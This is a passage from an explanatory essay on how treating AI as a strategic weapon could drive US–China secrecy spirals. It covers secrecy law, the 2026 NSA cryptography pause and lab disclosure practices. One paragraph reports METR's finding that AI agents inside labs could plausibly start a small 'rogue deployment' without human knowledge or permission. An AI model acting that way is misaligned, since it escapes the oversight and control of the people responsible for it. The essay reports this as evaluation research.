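# Secrecy Spirals When AI Is Treated as a Strategic Weapon

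## What a secrecy spiral is

In a secrecy spiral, one state decides that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a decisive weapon and hides its work on it. Its rival now sees less, assumes the worst, and hides and speeds up its own work, which gives the first state the same reasons to hide more and move faster. Some writers on international security fear that AI could set off such a spiral between rival states, above all the United States and China, even if neither government wants a confrontation.

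The full sequence is still a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, did not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. But parts of the sequence have happened before with other weapons, and evidence already exists on some parts of it in AI. It splits into five links, any of which could hold or fail:

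1. A government comes to see AI as a decisive weapon, so that whoever has the best systems first can impose terms on everyone else. Speeches, budgets and military contracts show how far a government believes this.
2. Rules and habits close off publication, disclosure and contact. Papers, company reports, visas and conference lists give researchers something to count.
3. Each side sees less of the other. This can fail even where the doors have shut, because spies, leaks and released products may keep a rival well informed.
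4. Analysts on each side move toward worst-case estimates, which plan for the most dangerous possibility the evidence allows and not the most likely one. Once archives open, historians can compare such estimates with what was really there.
5. Leaders answer with speed and more secrecy. Here the test is whether the estimates changed their decisions or whether they would have raced anyway.

A spiral also requires each government to respond to the other's new secrecy with at least as much of its own. If each responds with only half as much, the exchange dies out after a few rounds and leaves both sides somewhat more closed than before.

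### What there is to hide

Most of what a rival would like to know about AI is held by companies. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A lab may also have internal models, which it has built and may be using but has not released, so outsiders cannot try them.

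Governments can classify information, which legally limits who may see it and penalizes disclosure. They can also compartmentalize secret work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. The US Defense Department's Special Access Programs, which guard its most sensitive technologies and operations, are especially strict. Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that weapons derived from powerful AI might end up in these programs. They note that the Secretary of Defense can "waive" ordinary reporting on such a program, in which case only the leaders and a few staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees hear about it.

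Secrecy can start without a government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that before the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard held back results that might have helped Nazi Germany. Frontier labs have a more ordinary reason to keep quiet, since they compete with each other. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. These researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Observers who think this way may take a company's silence about a new model for government secrecy, whatever the company's motive.

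### The security dilemma

Secrecy spirals build on an idea much older than AI, the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) argued that states with no higher authority over them fear attack. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less so. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. Good intentions do not remove the problem because, as Jervis later wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, a state that is certain of its rival's goodwill today must still consider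 that the rival could change its mind. The word "spiral" also comes from Jervis. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the dilemma as the foundation of his "spiral model" and as the explanation of how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

Secrecy makes the dilemma worse by preventing inspection. Jervis argued that when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, inspection calms immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. He also described a failure of empathy in which leaders who think their own defensive purpose is obvious take a rival's alarm as proof of guilt. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A government that classifies its AI work to keep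 thieves out could easily make the same mistake about a rival who objects. Jervis also recorded the opposite error, in which the worst-case estimate is correct but leaders don't accept it. British leaders in the 1930s, alert to the danger of needless conflict, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

The severity of the dilemma depends on what a state stands to lose by waiting. When American officials argued over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Someone who believes AI is decisive reasons as the advocates did, and sees waiting to find out what a rival has as too dangerous.

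### The belief in a decisive weapon

Some prominent people hold that belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". That same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Current and former White House insiders told TIME, for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, that the Trump administration worried more about losing the technological lead to China than about runaway AI. The magazine judged that this belief shaped the government's approach more than any other. By September 2026, the president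 had written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Washington's actions fit the slogan less well. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They also find that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Some of the American talk of a race has commercial roots. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, though it acknowledges that some of the people telling the story believed it.

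The label "arms race" may also be wrong. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defense analyst Paul Scharre's view that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology and not a weapon anyone can count. He also holds that military spending on AI grows far more slowly than in real arms races, and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. An ordinary security dilemma is still enough to produce a secrecy spiral.

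Whether AI could be decisive is a separate, open question. Patell and Guest think it may not be technically possible, but they still expect the risk of extreme preventive action to rise if America's adversaries perceive a severe enough threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and rejects the premise that dominance brings safety, arguing that the security a state seeks this way turns into "cascading vulnerability". Neither point would stop a spiral whose participants believed otherwise.

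### Capability levels and methods

A state can keep secret both its AI's capability level, which is how much the system can do, and its methods, which are the techniques, code, data and training choices a lab uses to build it. A government or a company can reveal one and hide the other, and the two choices can affect a rival in opposite ways.

Hiding methods slows copying, which protects a lead while still letting the rival see roughly how big the lead is. Hiding capability levels protects much less, since knowing that a system can find flaws in software does not tell anyone how to build it. But it leaves the rival's planners guessing about how capable the other side's systems are, which is what they most want to know.

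The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb shows the difference. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Germany decided against a full bomb program in June 1942, while Manhattan Project scientists kept working in the belief that they were racing Hitler. They didn't know how far Germany had got, and anyone who knew could have told them without revealing any designs, but Germany was at war and had no reason to reassure anybody. The Manhattan Project tried to hide both its existence and its techniques, but it failed to protect the techniques. Spies passed on the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes.

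So a rough rule would be to keep methods secret but disclose capability levels. The rule has exceptions, because a visible leap can frighten people more than a hidden one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, there was panicked talk of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares plunged, although *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites later analysis that a naive extrapolation of existing trends would have predicted the model's performance.

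Levels and methods are also hard to separate in AI. If a lab lets a rival question its model at length to judge it, the rival can train its own model on the answers. Even an honest report of what a system can do may leave much uncertain. Rendall and colleagues describe AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and call current assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate.

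### Who has stated the worry

The triple risk in the title of the October 2026 paper by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung is that the United States could lose an AI race, that the race could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of AI. The paper discusses secrecy under loss of control, arguing that racing is "likely to promote secrecy", which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. It discusses misjudgment under war. Because nobody can count AI capabilities, two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. The paper adds that talk of a race could push China into one it is not now running. Together, these passages describe most of the spiral, but they barely explain how missing information leads to fear.

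Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, discusses that step in his 2025 essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He calls the problem "perception asymmetries". What one government considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another, and ambiguity that one culture accepts seems deceptive to another. These asymmetries also arise within a single government, where internal secrecy keeps policy analysts from knowing everything their own side knows, or from judging the classified claims they receive. Drexler thinks uncertainty about who would win gives each side a reason to cooperate, and he worries more about what happens when that uncertainty ends and one side concludes that it is losing.

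Belfield gave an early version of the warning in 2022, mainly for AI researchers who might one day feel called to join a national sprint. He advised them to check that the race is real and to be careful when secrecy is emphasized, because secrecy can hide the evidence against a race from the people in it. For example, Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning in the fall of 1944 that there was no German bomb program to deter, but a threat of deportation kept him from telling his colleagues why.

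In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman observed that the case for an American superintelligence project depends on the assumption that America's adversaries are racing too. That assumption is a guess, and launching the project could make it true. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a US national project would likely alarm other countries and could spur China either to enter the race or to threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider sabotage the natural response. They argue that a state will act to disable a rival's project rather than let the rival approach a monopoly on powerful AI. If they are right, leaders may respond to a worst-case estimate by attacking a rival's project instead of racing, which makes a wrong estimate more harmful.

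Reassuring foreign governments is also difficult. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could signal restraint by tightening oversight of any Special Access Program that holds AI-derived weapons. But they note that a foreign government might conclude from the announcement that such weapons are on the way.

### The main doubts

Much of the secrecy around AI is commercial, and companies would maintain it even if they had no foreign rivals. Theft also happens. Belfield grants that some secrecy is justified to keep dangerous knowledge from opponents, and Aschenbrenner, in *Lock Down the Labs*, complains that American labs are all but handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. In some formal models of technology races, developers take fewer risks when they cannot see how close their rivals are.

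Ignorance can also make analysts underestimate a rival. A commenter on Belfield's essay objected that its two main cases were false alarms and that it mentioned underestimates only in passing. One of those was the American prediction that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested theirs in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

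## How governments bring AI under secrecy rules

### The case for locking down the labs

The usual reason for keeping AI secret is the risk of theft. If a rival can copy a finished model, or the techniques behind it, the leading country's spending on chips, power and researchers helps the rival nearly as much. Aschenbrenner made this argument at length in Situational Awareness. He distinguished stealing model weights from stealing methods, which he called algorithmic secrets, and thought the methods needed protection first. The weights of GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, weren't worth much to China, he argued, but the labs were already developing the techniques that far stronger systems would depend on.

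He expected a well-guarded lead in methods to be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. By those estimates, a country that enforced the chip controls but let its methods leak would give away much more than it withheld.

He also thought secrecy would make AI safer. A lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but with a lead of only one or two months there would be a breakneck race and no margin. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to catch up and both countries would then have to race. His account is the reverse of a secrecy spiral, because he expected secrecy to prevent a race by preventing theft.

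Aschenbrenner doubted that companies could provide enough security alone. Precautions that slow one lab by 10 percent put it at a disadvantage to its competitors, even if the country would benefit from every lab adopting them. A company also cannot threaten its staff with prison for leaking. Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who estimated that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably steal the model weights if it made that its top priority. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances working in sealed rooms, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency.

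Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, nevertheless came to a similar view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, but the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and for new algorithms. Only high-risk models would come under a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

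Public evidence of theft is stronger for methods than for model weights. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, a Chinese national, with stealing files about the chips and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. Arnold also relies on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which describes attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and a way to reconstruct the design of a small AI model from the power its hardware draws. These findings show that labs are vulnerable. Gladstone also claims that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights and designs, but this is a judgment rather than a documented case.

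Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected America to lead by years if the labs kept their secrets. By December 2026, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind, according to an unnamed source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News. Either leaks or independent work by capable Chinese researchers could explain that small gap.

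Nuclear research provides a better example of secrecy slowing a rival. In the fall of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite, a cheap material, would work in a nuclear reactor, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish them. German physicists, whose own measurement of graphite was faulty, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set back the German program, but publishing Fermi's results could have corrected the mistake.

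### The American legal tools

No US law specifically makes AI secret, so the government would have to use rules it made for other purposes, most of which are poorly suited to private AI companies. China has its own controls, including limits on foreign travel by some AI researchers.

The usual route is classification by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets an authorized official classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the government must own it, control it, or have produced it or paid for its production. The order therefore applies much more easily to a model built under a Pentagon contract than to one that a company builds with its own money. It binds officials,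 contractors and others who accept a clearance, while the espionage laws can also apply to people who never had one. The order bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. It stays secret until the government declassifies it, and the rule applies even to a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the Act can be used to block publication. If an AI model produced a workable bomb design, the Act would presumably cover the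 design. It does not cover the techniques for building the model, and Congress would have to pass a new law to make them secret in the same way.

Patent law gives the government some power to keep private inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies inspect patent applications. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. More than 5,000 orders were in force throughout the 2010s. However, an order usually follows a patent application, and a lab that guards its methods as trade secrets doesn't have to file one.

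Export controls come closest to fitting AI labs, because they bind private companies that have no government contract. They cover knowledge as well as goods, so a company may need a license to send controlled technical data abroad or, under the "deemed export" rule, to share it with a foreign national in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. Published information is generally exempt from export controls, and the rule on weights exempted models that anyone could download.

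National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, limits secrecy by telling federal agencies to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, agencies must classify the work rather than use a vaguer restriction, unless a statute provides otherwise. The directive covers federally funded research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it excludes proprietary research. It therefore protects universities but does little for frontier labs, which fund their own work.

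### When the NSA tried voluntary review

Reagan's directive followed several years of argument over open science, some of the fiercest of it about cryptography. University researchers had begun publishing strong encryption methods in the mid-1970s, in a field where the NSA had worked almost alone.

The first attempts to restrain academic cryptographers relied on existing law. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing or presenting cryptography papers could violate arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford took legal advice and presented his group's results anyway. The next year the patent office put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months.

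The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review in 1981. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Some researchers took part, but the system never gained legal force and open publication became normal. Its limits were clear by 1989, when the NSA objected to a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and his employer, Xerox, agreed not to release it. A copy had already gone to reviewers, and it reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. The government's main effort, to control encryption software in the 1990s, also failed.

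Voluntary review relied on restraint from scattered academics whose careers depended on publishing. The NSA has a much easier task in AI because a few companies own the strongest models and the computers to run them, and these companies already keep secrets from each other.

### The encryption episode of 2026

The best-documented case of the US government restricting AI research also concerns cryptography. Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to help an attacker, and in 2026 AI models were becoming very good at mathematics.

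VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between the Trump administration and the frontier labs began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government AI testing office, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

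The administration asked the labs to pause their cryptography research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab complied, but Reuters' sources said all three had, in a story carried by Geo News. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, one source said, and Google's nearly stopped in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the *New York Times*' report that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. This would compartmentalize research inside a private company.

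The matter stayed secret for months, then came out over a confusing week. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum encryption and said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). In a second statement, the NSA and two other federal offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

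Readers had to work out how the two statements were related. Matishak and Martin (2026) found it unclear in *Feds* whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published research. In accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several widely used encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

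On Saturday, December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic cleared some of this up in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

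The obvious justification for the secrecy was that publishing these methods would have helped attackers first. People who find a security flaw commonly tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. But the NSA believes that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can break them, so each month without a warning left more messages exposed.

The December statements revealed a capability level to rival governments but hid the methods. They also omitted the dates when American models found the weaknesses. A planner in Beijing could have learned a lot from those dates about how fast the models are improving, and now has to guess.

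### Hidden checks on unreleased models

VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it isn't entirely clear why officials keep it hidden.

VandeHei doesn't name the models, the officials who made the decisions or the law they relied on, so his account is hard to check. He calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". That view has some merit, because the NSA has technical staff that other agencies lack, and quietly stopping a dangerous release is useful. But outsiders can't tell whether the agency stopped the right models, or stopped them for good reasons. If an expected American model fails to appear, foreign analysts can't tell whether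 it disappointed its makers or was so capable that the NSA held it back, and those explanations would lead to very different estimates of American strength.

### The September accord and the task force

The government's public arrangements with the labs are much looser. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

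The accord is voluntary, adds no regulatory requirements, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The four layers don't make anything secret, but they do little to inform outsiders because the auditors report to the company's own board.

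A few days later Trump put an intelligence official in charge of AI policy. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Trump had created a task force under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and that its members included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the agency. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

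The accord deals more with safety than with secrecy, but it soon proved useful for managing disclosure. When OpenAI and Anthropic issued their statement in December, Clayton published his own, reminding the companies that they had promised in the accord to act responsibly and in the interest of the American people and the world.

### How close this comes to classifying AI

No public evidence shows that the United States had classified a frontier model or its training methods by early December 2026. The labs paused one line of research at the NSA's request, and nobody has reported a legal penalty for refusing. They kept selling models and publishing other work. Anthropic even published a paper on post-quantum standards while its other cryptography research was reportedly on hold.

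For the research it covered, though, the request had much the same effect as classification. The companies restricted access to the findings, and the government had a say in what they told the public. The arrangement also lacked some protections of formal classification. An official who classifies a document under the executive order must be identifiable and must set a date or event for declassification, and people with authorized access can challenge the decision. A private request from an intelligence agency need not include any of these protections.

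The NSA may now want firmer rules. According to Geo News, the agency has shared proposals with the companies that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency is also considering a requirement that it see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for people who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would be its strictest restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

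OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions about encryption, which he called a special case. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. A more immediate difficulty is that many of the labs' staff are foreign. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work.

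## What AI companies publish and withhold

Governments have so far restricted little AI research. When outsiders don't know something about a frontier model, it is usually because a company chose not to publish it. The leading labs published far more a decade ago, and rivalry with China is only one of the reasons they have given for cutting back.

### From open papers to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders encouraged its researchers to publish papers and code and promised to share any patents with the world. In 2017, Google researchers also published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI used that design for its GPT series.

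OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, for fear that people would use it for disinformation and spam. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it withheld the weights of GPT-3 (the model's adjustable numbers, also called parameters) but still published a long paper giving the number of parameters (175 billion), the mix of training data and the amount of computing used.

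OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Its technical report of March 2023 gave the model's results on many exams, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored around the top tenth of test takers. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. He also said "We were wrong" about the company's earlier openness.

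OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4 but disclosed its level of capability, so a foreign government could still judge the model by its results or by getting hold of an account. Google, which had given the size of its PaLM model in 2022 (540 billion parameters), also withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023. By April 2025, the Financial Times reported, Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A new model now usually comes with a "system card", in which the lab reports test results and risks but says little about how it built the model.

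### The transparency index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the major developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from or how much computing it used. The latest scores, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), averaged 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year, Meta 29, and the French developer Mistral 37. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

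The drop in the average exaggerates the change. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all of which scored badly. Without those four, the average would have been close to 50, so they account for about half of the fall. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven received lower scores, while IBM and Writer improved, IBM to a record 95.

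The differences between companies suggest that commerce affects disclosure more than geopolitics does. xAI, which scored 14, operates under the same government as IBM and faces the same Chinese competitors. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Customers may influence that choice. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about the resources that go into a model.

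However, the index is a poor guide to what a rival state can learn, because it rewards many disclosures that would be of little use to a military planner, such as those on environmental impact.

### Why labs withhold

Commercial advantage is the easiest motive for secrecy to document, because labs admit to it. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw text in which the model works through a problem and cited "competitive advantage" as one reason. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about their training data.

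When labs fear misuse, they more often restrict access to a model than hide what it can do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems first. At the same time, it published a long account of the model's abilities, so rivals knew roughly what the model could do even though they couldn't use it.

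Labs tend to mention rival states when they talk about theft. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said that Chinese companies were constantly trying to train models on the answers of American ones. Its countermeasures included carefully choosing which frontier capabilities to include in released models. It also wanted to work with the US government against "efforts by adversaries and competitors to take US technology", a phrase that groups foreign states with business rivals. That March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned at the Council on Foreign Relations about Chinese spying on secrets worth $100 million that might amount to a few lines of code.

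Rivalry with China can also make a lab more open. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, and argued that open models made in America would spread "democratic AI rails". A month earlier the Trump administration had written in its AI plan that open models have "geostrategic value".

A secrecy spiral can explain only the withholding that rival states provoke, but companies' motives for withholding research are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic, for example, has for years used an explanation that covers several motives. In 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That reason applies equally to withholding results from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese military.

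### The gap between internal and released models

Labs often use a model themselves for weeks or months before outsiders can try it. Some of the best public evidence about these internal models comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored them. The evaluators concluded that AI agents working inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

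The companies kept considerable control over this exercise. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. They could also remove private information, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR held back a few unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A foreign analyst would want such comparisons to learn which company is ahead and by how much.

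METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a single company in more depth. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let the evaluators interview its staff, but they did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The team attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI's help with the research, with substantial uncertainty.

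Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. That reading fails once the company's internal models are included. Secrecy would therefore have led a rival who saw only the releases to underestimate Anthropic, whereas overestimating a competitor is the error that drives a secrecy spiral.

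Anthropic's public account was also milder than its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, it put its central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

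The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to exclude "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Earlier in the year, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, the public version omitted only five passages that the evaluators saw. The comparison is rough because the two documents differ in kind, but the November evidence concerned how the company makes progress, which is what competitors most want to copy.

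Some of the missing material may cover capability levels as well as methods. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow its progress. That analysis might help a competitor work faster, but it would also help a foreign government forecast how strong American models will be next year. With only the headline finding, that government's analysts know that progress has doubled in speed but not how long it can continue.

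Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text in late November. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused because the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), replying under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety. The committee belongs to an allied parliament and does not compete with Anthropic, but a leak from it would reach Beijing as easily as OpenAI.

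Labs also hold back whole models. Brinsa notes that while the public knows only one generation, the next may already be helping to build the one after it. Even friendly governments get limited answers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. In late November a British member of parliament asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed with Washington Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The reply, in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), neither confirmed the pause nor mentioned any such discussion.

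A lab's rivals face the same uncertainty, which can affect whether labs can slow down together. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) used a mathematical model of two competing firms and found that hiding internal capabilities makes it harder to sustain pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can keep up with.

### Chinese labs and open weights

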